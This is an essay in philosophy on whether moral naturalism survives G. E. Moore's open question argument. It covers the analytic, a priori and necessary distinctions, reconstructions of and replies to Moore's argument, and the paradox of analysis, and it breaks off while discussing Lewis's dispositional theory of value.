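# Necessary but not analytic: whether naturalist accounts of moral terms survive Moore's open question argument

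## Analytic truth, necessary truth and moral naturalism

Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean, what (if anything) moral judgements describe, and how anyone could find out whether those judgements are true. One of its long-running disputes is about moral naturalism, the view that moral properties such as goodness and wrongness exist and are natural properties, open to broadly scientific study much as weight and health are. G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that this view cannot be right. Whatever natural property someone proposes as the meaning of "good", he held, a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good.

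According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006, revised 2024), metaethicists now commonly hold that the open question argument has no force against naturalism as such unless someone can repair or extend it. The usual diagnosis is that Moore showed something about the word "good" but much less about goodness. Goodness might be a natural property, and necessarily so, even though "good" does not mean the same as any word for that property. Whether this diagnosis works depends on distinctions that philosophers once failed to draw.

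### Meaning, knowledge and what might have been otherwise

An analytic truth is true in virtue of what its words mean, while a synthetic truth depends on more than meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) opens with an example of each. Anyone who knows what "paediatrician" means can see that paediatricians are doctors, and a person who denied it would seem to have misunderstood the word. But knowing whether paediatricians are rich takes some knowledge of their incomes. The German logician Gottlob Frege proposed showing that a sentence is analytic by replacing words with synonyms until it becomes a truth of logic. Replacing "paediatricians" with "doctors who specialise in children" turns "all paediatricians are doctors" into "all doctors who specialise in children are doctors". Sentences of this form are true whatever nouns and verbs one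 puts in, as in "all cats that chase mice are cats".

A truth is a priori if someone can know it by reflection, without evidence from experience, and a posteriori if knowing it takes such evidence. A person can work out that 17 is prime without observing anything, but has to look to know that it is raining. In *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 lectures, Saul Kripke pointed out that a truth that can be known a priori can also be known from experience. Someone who believes that a large number is prime because a computer gave that answer relies on evidence from experience about the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, but another person could know the same truth without such evidence by doing the calculation.

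A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise or, as it is usually put, if it is true in every possible world, where a possible world is a complete way things might have been. A truth is contingent if it might have been false. It is contingent that Richard Nixon won the American presidential election of 1968, since he might have lost, but it is necessary that nine is greater than seven. Necessity in this sense has nothing to do with words or knowledge.

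Philosophers have at times used "analytic", "a priori" and "necessary" interchangeably, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* notes. In *Quine on the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Gillian Russell (2014) traces this to the logical positivists, an early twentieth-century movement that wanted to ground all knowledge in experience. Necessary truths were a problem for them, because observing how things are does not seem to show how they must be. Analyticity seemed to offer a solution. If a sentence is true by its meaning, it is true whatever the world is like, and speakers who know what it means can work out that it is true without looking.

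Kripke objected that identifying necessary truths with a priori truths needs an argument, and that nobody had given one. His example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Arithmetic settles whether any particular even number is such a sum, so the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false. But when Kripke lectured, nobody had proved or refuted it, so nobody knew a priori which it was, and he saw no guarantee that a finite mind could. He went on to argue that some truths are necessary but a posteriori. The example of this that moral philosophers have since relied on most is "water is H2O". There are probably also contingent truths that someone can know a priori. If people fix the length of a metre by a certain stick in Paris, they know without measuring that the stick is a metre long, though it might have been shorter.

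Kripke stipulates that an analytic truth is true in all possible worlds by virtue of its meaning, so whatever is analytic is also necessary and a priori. But a necessary or a priori truth may not be analytic.

### Concepts and properties

A cook who asks for salt and a chemist who asks for sodium chloride want the same stuff, though neither need know it. The cook may not know what sodium is, and may sincerely wonder whether the powder in a jar marked "NaCl" belongs in soup. Their concepts differ, but both pick out the same property, since being salt just is being sodium chloride. So the fact that a doubt makes sense to someone is not, on its own, evidence of two properties.

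Moore did not separate claims about moral concepts from claims about moral properties. He coined the phrase "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake he saw in his opponents, and PhilPapers' *The Naturalistic Fallacy* lists among its senses both the claim that non-moral terms can define moral concepts and the claim that moral properties are identical with non-moral ones. Tristram McPherson, in *Semantic Challenges to Normative Realism*, reads Moore's argument as an attack on the definition of concepts. On that reading, the argument applies to properties only if we add the premise that two concepts cannot pick out the same property when one cannot be defined by the other. The salt example shows that this premise is false as a general rule. It might still hold for moral concepts if there is something special about them, and much of the later debate is over whether there is.

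### Naturalism, its varieties and its rival

Analytic naturalism holds that moral words can be defined in non-moral words by analysing their meaning. Jussi Suikkanen (2016), in *Naturalism in Metaethics*, gives two old examples, which readers often attribute to Thomas Hobbes and John Stuart Mill, sometimes with little textual support. On the first, to call something good is to mean that one desires it. On the second, "right" means whatever brings about more pleasure for everyone than anything else the agent could do. Such analyses are attractive because desire and pleasure are not mysterious, so defining moral words in terms of them would explain both what moral talk is about and how people know moral truths.

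Synthetic naturalists hold that moral properties are natural properties, but they don't claim that moral terms can be defined in non-moral ones. They think that "good" and some non-moral expression may name the same property, as "salt" and "sodium chloride" do, even though no analysis of meaning would reveal it. Some doubt that there is any such non-moral expression. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy named their position one-term naturalism: goodness is a natural property, and the only term that refers to it is a moral one. When asked which natural property goodness is, a one-term naturalist such as Nicholas Sturgeon replies "goodness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral naturalism defends this answer, which may sound evasive, as coherent and complete, because naturalism doesn't require every natural property to have a non-moral name. Trivial names such as "the subject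 of *Principia Ethica*" don't count, because they pick out goodness in non-moral words without teaching anyone anything about it. A one-term naturalist proposes no equivalence for Moore to question, and so has none to offer as an explanation of what goodness consists in.

Non-naturalists agree with naturalists that there are moral properties but deny that these properties are natural. They think moral properties are a kind of their own, and not supernatural, as goodness would be if it were identical with what God wills. Expressivists avoid this dispute by holding that moral judgements fundamentally express attitudes or plans rather than describe. They can therefore accept a thoroughly scientific picture of the world without having to find goodness in it.

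What makes a property natural is harder to say, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on naturalism calls the matter "a bit of a muddle". Suikkanen sets out three proposals: natural properties are those people can detect with their senses, those that take part in causes and effects, or those scientists rely on in their best explanations. All three face objections. If there were a God who intervened in the world, supernatural properties would have effects too, so the second proposal would count them as natural. Philosophers of science have never agreed on what distinguishes scientific methods from others. It is also odd to define a kind of property by how people come to know about it. Russ Shafer-Landau holds that more fundamental natural facts entirely constitute the moral facts, which sounds like naturalism, yet he calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks people know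 moral truths by intuition and by bringing their judgements into balance, not by scientific methods. Critics say he has mislabelled his own view. Moore later admitted that his attempts in *Principia* to explain "non-natural" were untenable, as the encyclopedia's *Moral Non-Naturalism* recounts. Stephanie Leary's *What is Moorean Non-naturalism?* (2019) observes that most writers on both sides just stipulate a meaning.

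Some stipulation is needed to define "natural", and the usual definition is adequate here. A property is natural if people can find out which things have it by broadly scientific methods. This definition covers analytic naturalism, even though analytic naturalists hold that moral principles are matters of meaning and so knowable a priori. Someone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" can know a priori that pleasant things are good, but still has to find out by observation which things are pleasant, and hence which are good.

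### Four questions for any equivalence

Most naturalist proposals contain or imply a claim of the form "a thing is M if and only if it is N", where M is a moral word and N is a non-moral expression. We can ask four questions about such a claim.

1. Is it necessary, or could there have been an M that was not N, or an N that was not M?
2. Is it a priori, so that someone could come to know it by reflection alone?
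3. Is it analytic, that is, true in virtue of what "M" and "N" mean?
4. Is it an identity, so that being M and being N are one property, or are there two that always go together?

Two examples from outside ethics mark the extremes. Suppose that every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa. This equivalence is not necessary, since an animal with only one of the two organs was surely possible. It is not a priori, since nobody could know it without dissecting animals, and it is not analytic, since the meanings of the words do not settle it. Having a heart is also not the same property as having a kidney. By contrast, "an animal is a vixen if and only if it is a female fox" is necessary, a priori and analytic, and being a vixen is the same property as being a female fox.

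The difficult cases are those in between, where the answers to the four questions differ. If a claim is analytic, the answer to the other three questions is also yes, since two expressions with the same meaning name the same property; otherwise, those questions remain open. An identity of properties guarantees necessity only if both expressions are rigid designators, meaning that each picks out the same thing in every possible world in which it picks out anything. Goodness is the subject of *Principia Ethica*, but not necessarily, since "the subject of *Principia Ethica*" would have picked out something else if Moore had written on another topic. Philosophers also dispute whether necessity guarantees identity. A figure with three angles must have three sides, but some hold that being triangular and being trilateral are two properties.

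The naturalist's usual formula, "necessary but not analytic", also covers two different kinds of truth. Some are a posteriori, such as the truth that water is H2O. Others, if Immanuel Kant was right, are synthetic and a priori. Kant's example was 7 + 5 = 12, which he thought we can know without evidence from experience even though the concept of twelve is not contained in the concepts of seven, five and addition. (Frege tried to show that arithmetic is analytic, and the example is still disputed.) A philosopher who models "right actions are those that maximise happiness" on the water case must say what sort of experience could count as evidence for it. One who models it on Kant's arithmetic does not have to do this, and can explain Moore's open questions by saying that the answer takes more thought than most people have given it. But non-naturalists can use the second model too. Moore himself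 believed that there are truths of the form "everything that is N is good", and denied only that they are true by meaning. Showing that a moral equivalence is necessary and a priori therefore does not establish naturalism, which also needs an argument that the moral property and the natural property are identical.

All this assumes a line between analytic and synthetic truths, and W. V. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, denied that anyone had drawn one. Frege's account of analyticity relies on synonyms, so Quine asked what makes two expressions synonymous. Dictionaries only report synonymy that already exists. He considered defining synonyms as expressions that one can exchange in any sentence without turning a truth into a falsehood. In a language without the word "necessarily", the two phrases about hearts and kidneys would pass that test though they are not synonyms. In a language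 with it, Quine thought, nobody can understand "necessarily" without already understanding "analytic". H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that "means the same as" is ordinary English, and that this is enough to give "analytic" a sense. Gilbert Harman answered on Quine's behalf that philosophers use the phrase in a technical sense of their own. Grice and Strawson's reply looks strong for words like "vixen" and "fortnight" but weaker for contested words. When a court in Ontario had to consider whether the law could confine marriage to heterosexual couples, philosophers for the opposing parties gave contrary accounts of what "marriage" means. If Quine is right, analytic naturalists have nothing left to assert, and Moore loses the contrast between questions that meaning closes and questions that it leaves open. Non-naturalists lose the a priori knowledge on which they rely for moral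 principles, since Quine thought that experience could lead us to revise any belief, even a law of logic. Synthetic naturalists lose least, because they never needed definitions that are true by meaning. But Quine is not a straightforward ally for them, because he distrusted "necessarily" as much as "analytic", and their own formula needs "necessarily".

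## “Good means pleasant”: Moore's open question argument

Moore makes his argument in a few pages of *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*. He begins by explaining that he wants a definition that says what a thing is composed of. He has no objection to people defining "good" by announcing how they intend to use the word or by reporting how English speakers use it. A horse can be defined in Moore's sense because it has four legs, a head, a heart and a liver, arranged in a certain way, and we could think about horses just as accurately, if more laboriously, by thinking of those parts. We can even define things that nobody has seen, for example by telling a stranger that a chimaera has the head and body of a lioness, a goat's head growing out of its back, and a snake for a tail. But only things with parts can be defined this way. Nobody can explain yellow to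 a person who has never seen it, and Moore thought that goodness was simple in the same way.

Moore writes that "propositions about the good are all of them synthetic and never analytic". Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself, therefore cannot defend their view by saying that this is what "good" means. Moore did not conclude from this that hedonism is false. He allowed that all good things may share some other property, just as all yellow things affect light in a certain way. He first describes the naturalistic fallacy as the mistake of finding such a property and taking it to be goodness itself.

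### Two experiments

Moore says that if goodness is not simple, either it is complex, as a horse is, or "good" means nothing and ethics has no subject. He tries to rule out both options by asking readers to notice what they have in mind when they ask certain questions.

To argue that goodness is not complex, Moore considers a definition he thinks more plausible than most: to be good is to be something we desire to desire. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish she didn't, and wish she had more desire to exercise. On this definition, exercise is good and the cigarette is not. Moore names no one who held the view. Charles Pigden's *Desiring to Desire* traces it to Bertrand Russell, who proposed it in 1897 in a paper to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society whose secrets Moore scrupulously kept. David Lewis defended a modified version of it in 1989.

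Moore supposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire" and asks whether it is good to desire to desire A. This question seems as easy to understand as whether A is good. But under this definition it becomes whether we desire to desire to desire to desire A, and nobody who asks whether it is good to desire to desire A has anything so complicated in mind. Moore adds that even if everything we desire to desire is in fact good, we understand very well what it would be to doubt it, so being good and being what we desire to desire must be two different notions.

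The point about complexity is weak. To ask whether someone is the great-aunt of a great-aunt is to ask whether she is the sister of a grandparent of the sister of a grandparent, but few people who ask it have anything so elaborate in mind. Later philosophers took up the point about doubt instead.

Moore then says that anyone who asks whether pleasure is good after all can see that he is not merely wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. Puzzlingly, he offers this as an argument against the option that "good" means nothing. William Shaw suggests in *Moore's Ethics* that Moore was worried that "good" might have no meaning of its own, which would be so if it were just another word for something simple like pleasure.

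Some questions do not allow this kind of doubt. Pigden's example is "Are bachelors unmarried?", which anyone who understands the words can answer. Shaw imagines someone who says he knows Charles is a widower but wonders whether Charles was ever married. We would think the speaker had not grasped the word "widower". Philosophers call such questions closed. If a man enjoys seeing a rival humiliated, his enjoyment is certainly pleasant, but people disagree about whether it is good. Those who say it isn't need not have misunderstood "good" or "pleasant", so philosophers call this question open.

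### The argument in steps

Moore never set his argument out formally. Pigden's reconstruction comes to this:

1. For every natural property N, the question "Are things that are N good?" is open.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see on reflection that they do.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any expression for a natural property (from 1 and 2).
4. If two expressions differ in meaning, they stand for different properties.
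5. So goodness is not a natural property (from 3 and 4).

Steps 2 and 4 are bridging premises. Step 2 lets Moore infer a difference in meaning from an open question, and step 4 lets him infer a difference in property from a difference in meaning. He would hardly have noticed that he needed step 4 because, as Neil Sinclair (2019) explains in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, he held that the meaning of a word is the thing it stands for. Frege had distinguished a word's sense, roughly the way it presents something, from its reference, the thing presented, but Moore had no place for senses. So he could say he had no interest in words and still argue from what people have in mind when they use them.

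Most of the later replies deny one of the bridging premises. Synthetic naturalists deny step 4. Pigden thinks that Bob Durrant, in 1970, was perhaps the first to point out that Moore needs this premise and that it depends on Moore's theory of meaning. Hilary Putnam and the "Cornell realists", naturalists including Nicholas Sturgeon, also rejected it. The Cornell realists took the discovery that water is H2O as their model. Analytic naturalists such as Lewis deny step 2, because they think a definition can be true without being obvious. Casimir Lewy had made that point in 1964, but it got little notice. If step 2 were true, no correct definition could teach a competent speaker anything, a difficulty known as the paradox of analysis. Pigden replaces step 2 with a weaker premise, on which speakers' doubts are evidence of a difference in meaning but not proof. Expressivists can accept everything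 up to step 3 but not step 4, because they deny that the main function of "good" is to stand for a property.

Even if Moore is entitled to step 3, it settles only one of the four questions we can ask about "a thing is good if and only if it is pleasant", whether it is analytic. Moore also answered no to the question about identity, but that answer needs step 4. On the other two questions, his view was closer to the hedonist's than one might expect. He thought the equivalence was false, partly because hedonism leaves out the value of beauty. But in *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) also held that a claim about what is good in itself, if true at all, is true in all cases, and that no other truth can serve as evidence for it. So if hedonism had been true, it would have been something close to a necessary truth that people could know without observation.

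### Pleasure is pleasant

Moore has another argument against "good means pleasant", which Pigden thinks readers too often confuse with the open question argument. If the definition is right, then "pleasant things are good" says only that pleasant things are pleasant. But hedonists say that pleasant things are good to persuade people to pursue them, and nobody has a reason to pursue pleasant things just because pleasant things are pleasant. Russell, whom Moore had by then converted, made the same point about philosophers who define "better" as "more evolved". They tell us to prefer the more evolved because it is better, which on their own account means that it is more evolved. Russell calls this a "barren tautology" that "can be no basis for action".

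Moore also thought that such definitions make moral argument impossible. Suppose that one philosopher defines "good" as "pleasant" and another defines it as "desired". The second may prove that pleasure is not what people desire, but this does not show that the first is wrong about what is good. Moore compares them to two people, one of whom defines a triangle as a circle and the other as a straight line. Proving that circles are not straight lines would not refute either definition. If the philosophers are instead arguing about how most people use the word "good", Moore objects that common usage is an absurd reason for doing anything.

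Moore took the tautology argument from Henry Sidgwick, who had used it on Jeremy Bentham. Bentham says that the greatest happiness of everyone concerned is the right end of human action, and elsewhere seems to use "right" to mean "conducive to the general happiness". Combining the two claims gives the tautology that the general happiness is the end of those actions that are conducive to the general happiness. Moore concludes that the principle about happiness might still be true, but that Bentham's definition doesn't support it.

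The argument therefore applies to fewer naturalists than Moore hoped. It rules out using a definition of "good" as a reason to pursue the thing defined. Pigden observes that Russell and Lewis were not urging anyone to pursue what we desire to desire. They defined "good" this way to explain why people who think something good are usually moved to pursue it, and a truth by meaning is enough for that purpose. Thomas Hobbes could have conceded that "obeying the sovereign is right" is a tautology that moves nobody, because he relied on fear of punishment to motivate obedience. Arthur Prior likewise thought Moore had exposed an inconsistency in some naturalists without disproving naturalism.

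A hedonist can also reply that the reason to seek pleasure lies in what pleasure is like, and that calling it good was never meant to add to that reason. Moore's argument does not rule out natural facts being reasons. The reply is consistent, but a hedonist who makes it gives up what hedonists usually wanted from the definition, a way to settle the dispute with people who think some pleasures are bad.

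Pigden suggests that Moore may have noticed these limits. The tautology argument was already in an 1898 draft, while the open question argument came later, and Moore may have devised it to deal with Russell's theory. The dates are awkward for this suggestion because Russell had presented his paper in 1897, before that draft, so Pigden has to suppose that Moore took some time to see the problem.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

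William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore begs the question. He argued that one must already know that goodness is indefinable to call defining it a fallacy. He also argued that when a naturalist offers "pleasure is the good" as a definition, Moore has no right to reply that it is really a claim about two different things. Nicholas Shackel's *Constructing a Moorean ‘open question’ argument* (2021) answers that Frankena attacked the accusation of fallacy and ignored the argument for it, which Moore gives in section 13.

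But a version of the objection also applies to step 1. On one common account, a question is open if the meanings of its words do not settle it. Anyone who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" will then deny that "Are pleasant things good?" is open, and Moore has only contradicted them. Sinclair considers other senses of "open". Perhaps a question is open if people cannot settle it at once by reflecting on what they mean. A hedonist can accept that "Are pleasant things good?" is open in this sense, but then there is little reason to accept step 2, since working out what we mean may take a long time. Stephen Darwall, Allan Gibbard and Peter Railton proposed in 1992 that a question is open if we can easily imagine what it would be like to dispute the answer. They admitted that openness in this sense creates only a presumption against the definition, because our sense that "good" has a special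 meaning might be an illusion. So Moore can avoid arguing in a circle, but only by giving up the claim to have proved his conclusion.

Shackel tries to recover the proof without relying on openness. In his 21-step reconstruction, Moore asks us to consider the questions whether something is good and whether it is pleasant, and to notice that these are different thoughts. Understanding both questions guarantees only that we have genuine thoughts in mind, not just words. We can compare the two thoughts without any view about whether goodness is definable, so we do not assume the conclusion. Thomas Baldwin had objected that people can be mistaken about their own thoughts. Shackel replies that we need not be infallible, and that it is enough if careful people can tell simple and familiar thoughts apart.

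The reply seems fair, but it supports Moore's argument only up to step 3, since thoughts about salt also differ from thoughts about sodium chloride. Shackel concedes that his version does not refute naturalists who agree that goodness is simple and indefinable but say that it is natural. To answer them, he turns to Moore's remark that whoever thinks of intrinsic value has before his mind the unique property that "good" stands for. If thinking of goodness acquainted us with the property itself, clearly enough to see what it is and is not, then a difference between thoughts would be good evidence of a difference between properties, and something like step 4 would hold for moral words. It is hard to tell by introspection whether we have this kind of acquaintance with goodness. A person who thinks about water is thinking about H2O, but cannot discover that water contains hydrogen by attending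 to the thought.

Shackel also defends Moore against Fred Feldman, who complained in 2005 that Moore was careless. Feldman charged that Moore confuses words with the things they stand for, "is good" with "goodness", and the "is" in "Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens" with the "is" in "the sky is blue", and that he uses "mean" and "denote" inconsistently. The charge about "is" looks wrong. Moore points out that people who say that an orange is yellow are not committed to thinking that "orange" means "yellow", and he accuses his opponents of this same confusion. He also says plainly that he wants to define a thing, not a word. Feldman has a better case on terminology. Sinclair lists "notion", "predicate", "property", "quality", "meaning" and "sense" among Moore's terms for what "good" stands for. These terms are equivalent if the meaning of a word is the property it stands for. Readers who reject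 that theory often cannot tell whether Moore is talking about the concept or the property, and the difference is crucial at step 4.

### From some definitions to all

Moore tried his experiment on a couple of definitions and invited his readers to continue with others. Step 1 covers every natural property, however complicated, but Sinclair points out that Moore supports it only with examples. Stephen Finlay, an analytic naturalist, pressed this complaint in 2014, arguing that a few failed definitions do not show that all definitions fail.

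Shaw replies that we can read Moore as challenging us to find a definition of "good" that escapes the objection. He compares "good" with "knowledge". People who first hear that knowledge is justified true belief may wonder whether that is right, then grow surer as they think about it, whereas proposed definitions of "good" do not become more convincing on reflection. The comparison helps Moore less than it seems to because, as Shaw says himself, few epistemologists now accept that definition of knowledge without qualification. The lack of an agreed replacement is little reason to think that knowledge lies beyond the reach of science.

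A better reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005) suggests, is that the examples are stronger evidence if they all fail for the same reason. If "pleasant", "desired" and "more evolved" fail because of a general gap between moral and non-moral words, we can expect the next candidate to fail too, but we could not expect this if each failed for its own reason. Shaw thinks there is such a gap, because to call something good is to commend it, and no mere description does that. Derek Parfit's later arguments against naturalism start from a related thought. But this was not Moore's explanation. He thought we hardly ever judge something good without having some attitude towards it, but denied that this is always so. Shaw's explanation is also at least as useful to expressivists, who agree that moral words do something that descriptions do not.

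### Moore's second thoughts

Moore wrote in the preface to *Principia* that he was painfully aware of its defects. When it was reissued in 1922, he added a note saying that he still agreed with its main tendency and conclusions, but that if he began to correct it he would end up rewriting the whole book. Not long before, he had drafted and abandoned a longer preface, which was first published in 1993. Sinclair reports that in this draft Moore called his treatment of the naturalistic fallacy "a mass of confusions" with a core that was "true and important".

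Part of the trouble was that he had run several claims together: that good has no definition, that it is not identical with any other property, and that it is not identical with any natural or metaphysical property. (Metaphysical properties, for Moore, relate things to a reality beyond the senses.) He now preferred the last claim. Simplicity had come to matter less to him, and he was willing to allow a definition of "good" in other moral words, such as "what one ought to desire". But his preferred claim depends on what "natural" means. He had given up the explanation in *Principia* and now proposed that natural properties are those the natural sciences and psychology deal with, but he then admitted that it was unclear which those are. He finally claimed only that goodness is distinct from every property in a large but limited class, and the draft stops before he has made clear what the class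 is. He also granted that "fallacy" might be the wrong word for the mistake. Going by Shaw's account, he never explicitly considered the view that goodness is natural although "good" has no natural definition.

He retracted another claim sooner. In *Principia*, he had defined "one ought to do this" as "this will produce the most good possible". Russell pointed out in 1904 that the open question argument works against this definition too, since people who say that we ought to do what produces the most good do not mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore was persuaded, and by 1912 he was treating "ought" as a separate concept. This supports the argument, since it defeated a definition that its own inventor believed. But it also shows that inspecting one's thoughts is unreliable, since Moore was as practised at it as anyone and still mistook two notions for one. If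 people can see sameness of meaning where there is none, they can presumably also miss it where it exists, contrary to step 2.

### From ordinary meaning to moral facts

Wade Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, argues from the ordinary meaning of "ought" that facts about moral obligation are not natural. He describes his argument as in one sense the opposite of Moore's, because it starts from a closed question. People ordinarily distinguish what is the case from what ought to be, and he takes it to be part of the ordinary meaning of "ought" that moral obligation does not have only descriptive characteristics. On his account, natural facts are those that the language of psychology and the natural sciences can state completely. Descriptive language can state whatever that language can, so all natural facts are descriptive. Given the ordinary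 meaning of "ought", facts about moral obligation are not descriptive, so they are not natural.

One-term naturalists would reject this account of natural facts, since they do not think that every natural fact can be stated in non-moral terms. The step from the meaning of "ought" to the nature of the facts is even more doubtful. Tisthammer grants in a footnote that some description might fit all obligatory actions and no others, without any possible exception, and still not give the sense of "obligatory", just as "H2O" does not give the sense of "water". But chemists can say completely what water is, though nobody could learn it from the word, and Tisthammer needs a reason why the same could not be true of obligation.

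Whether his conclusion follows depends on what makes a fact descriptive. If a fact is descriptive only when the words we ordinarily use for it have a descriptive sense, then it does follow. But by the same standard, the fact that there is water in a glass is not a chemical fact, and we learn nothing from this about what is in the glass. If instead a fact is descriptive when any description at all can state it, the ordinary meaning of "ought" does not show that moral facts are non-descriptive, unless a difference in meaning always brings a difference in fact, which is Moore's step 4 applied to facts instead of properties.

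Tisthammer can do without step 4 if the meaning of "ought" restricts what the word can stand for. He illustrates this with the invented word "blarg". If "blarg" means a supernatural deity, then no natural thing is a blarg, whatever scientists discover. Similarly, if part of what "ought" means is that no description could fully capture what it stands for, then no natural fact is a moral fact. This argument is compatible with there being no moral facts at all, and Tisthammer notes that it may need the assumption that there are some. It is also unclear whether the ordinary word means anything so strong. People who would never confuse "he lied" with "he ought not to have lied" may have no opinion about whether a long enough description could capture what obligation consists in. Tisthammer's conclusion is conditional on the ordinary meaning being as he describes it. He allows that naturalists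 may use moral words in another sense, but warns that they may then be talking past everyone else.

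## “A brother is a male sibling”: true definitions that are not obvious

Moore's step from an open question to a difference in meaning assumes that if two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see on reflection that they do. This assumption makes trouble for the analysis of concepts, the kind of work to which Moore gave much of his career. Three claims about analysis look plausible, but they cannot all be true:

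- A correct analysis of an expression gives another expression with the same meaning.
- If two expressions have the same meaning, a statement that equates them tells a competent speaker nothing new.
- Some correct analyses tell competent speakers something new.

Philosophers call this the paradox of analysis. C. H. Langford gave its standard statement in an essay for Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942), a volume in which Moore replied to his critics. Langford wrote that if the two expressions have the same meaning, "the analysis states a bare identity and is trivial", and if they do not, it is incorrect.

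### Moore's reply to Langford

Langford suggested that an analysis might simply report that two phrases mean the same. Moore disagreed. If someone pointed to two phrases in a language he didn't know and told him that they had the same meaning, he would understand this perfectly but learn nothing about any concept.

Langford also described a looser kind of analysis that would include "a cube is a cube with twelve edges". He pointed out that people recognise dice and sugar lumps as cubes without knowing how many edges a cube has. To find out by counting, they must already recognise the thing as a cube, so having twelve edges cannot be part of their notion of a cube. Moore accepted this and concluded that the number of edges does not belong in the analysis of "cube", even though being a cube logically entails having twelve edges. So the equivalence is necessary, and anyone can work it out by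 reflection, but it does not give the meaning of the word.

Moore's reply sets three conditions on a correct analysis. It must be impossible to know that the analysed concept applies to a thing without knowing that the analysing concept does, and impossible to verify the first without verifying the second. Any expression for the analysed concept must also be synonymous with any expression for the analysing concept. Moore adds that the analysis must explicitly mention concepts that the original expression does not, as "male sibling" mentions being male and being a sibling while "brother" mentions neither.

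These conditions do not resolve the paradox. If being a brother is the same thing as being a male sibling, then "to be a brother is to be a male sibling" seems to make the same statement as "to be a brother is to be a brother", which nobody would call an analysis. Moore thought that the two statements must differ because both are about the expressions used as well as the concept. He couldn't explain this by splitting the analysis into a claim about words and a claim about the concept, because he could not say what the second claim would be. He admitted that "in what sense they are about the expressions used I cannot see clearly", and that he therefore had no clear solution. O'Connor (1980) remarks in *Moore and the Paradox of Analysis* that Moore did not develop the suggestion further. Moore was not even sure that "brother" and "male sibling" are synonymous in every sense, since "male sibling"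 would be a bad translation of the French *frère*.

### Same content, different structure

Using Frege's distinction between sense and reference, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptions of Analysis in Analytic Philosophy* suggests that an analysis might be correct if both expressions have the same reference, and informative if the second has a different or more articulated sense. But "salt is sodium chloride" also meets this standard, and it is a discovery in chemistry. If it counted as an analysis, there would be no difference between analytic and synthetic naturalism. The two expressions in a correct analysis must share more than their reference, but they need not have exactly the same sense.

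Theodore Schick, in *Analysis and Analyticity*, looks for a middle position. He compares concepts to the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit, where the same lines form different patterns. The concept of a male sibling contains maleness explicitly, because nobody can think of male siblings without thinking of being male. The concept of a brother contains it implicitly, because someone can think of brothers without thinking of maleness, but anyone who has the concept would agree that all brothers are male once the idea of maleness came up. For Schick, a correct analysis has the same content as the original concept and is informative because it makes more of that content explicit. He thinks this improves on Moore's suggestion, since a German who knew no English would not learn from an analysis about English words what an English speaker learns from it, and philosophical insights ought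 to survive translation.

The solution works well for "brother", but only because nobody disputes the definition. On Schick's account, one concept implicitly contains another only if everyone who has the first would accept the connection on thinking of the second. So if one competent person understands a proposed definition, considers it and rejects it, the definition is wrong. This is close to the assumption that caused the trouble. Under this account, a correct analysis can surprise someone who had not thought of it, but it cannot be controversial among people who have. Naturalists need it to be possible for a controversial definition to be true, because all of theirs are controversial.

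### Using a word without being able to define it

According to the same encyclopedia entry, the open question argument, put generally, is the paradox of analysis. If a definition would teach a competent speaker something, then before learning it the speaker could doubt whether the things that fit the definition are the things the word applies to. The question was therefore open and, if open questions refute definitions, the definition is false. This reasoning applies outside ethics too. Pigden points out that this is awkward for Moore, whose later work would have been pointless if open questions did refute definitions.

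A defender of Moore could answer that this does little damage to his argument if every correct definition is as obvious as the one for "brother". So we need a definition that is clearly correct but not obvious. One example is the definition of a circle as a figure in a plane whose points are all the same distance from a given point. Children can use the word correctly to tell circles from ovals long before they could give this definition, and a child who hears it may have to draw a few figures with a pin and string before she agrees.

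Langford explains how a true definition can fail to be obvious. Suppose a child learns "square" from someone who says yes to some objects and no to others. She will then recognise something as square only if it has four sides, but she need not be able to count to four. The number of sides guides her judgement although she has never noticed it. Similarly, English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", though few of them could state the rule. If understanding a word is an ability to apply it to new cases, a definition describes that ability, and people can have an ability without being able to describe it.

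Moore's assumption fits instead with what Laskowski and Finlay, in *Conceptual Analysis in Metaethics*, call the classical theory of concepts. On this theory, having a concept consists in grasping its definition, and we can tell what our concepts are by reflecting on them. If that were right, a speaker who reflected on a correct definition would recognise something she already had in mind. Laskowski and Finlay note that the open question argument relies heavily on this theory.

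Moore could still say that the circle is like the cube. Someone can know that a plate is round without knowing anything about its centre, so by his first condition the definition gives a necessary truth about circles and not the meaning of "circle". This is consistent, but very few definitions would then give the meaning of a word. It is harder to say the same about a definition that Langford mentions in passing, of a lie as an assertion by which the speaker tries to make the hearer think he believes something that he does not. Suppose a host wants his guest to stay and tells her that the last train has gone. He thinks it hasn't, but in fact it left early. According to the definition he lied, although what he said was true. Many competent speakers would hesitate to agree, and some who came to agree would be surprised. They seem to have learned something about what they meant by "lie", since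 they have discovered nothing new about trains or hosts.

### What we would desire under ideal conditions

Lewis and Michael Smith both defend definitions of this kind in ethics. According to Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), values are the things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. To value a thing, for Lewis, is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we are as fully acquainted with the thing in imagination as we can be. Someone who has never heard a string quartet may have no wish to want to hear one. Whether listening to one is a value depends on whether she would have that wish if she knew vividly what it is like. The definition Moore attacked instead concerned what we desire to desire as we are.

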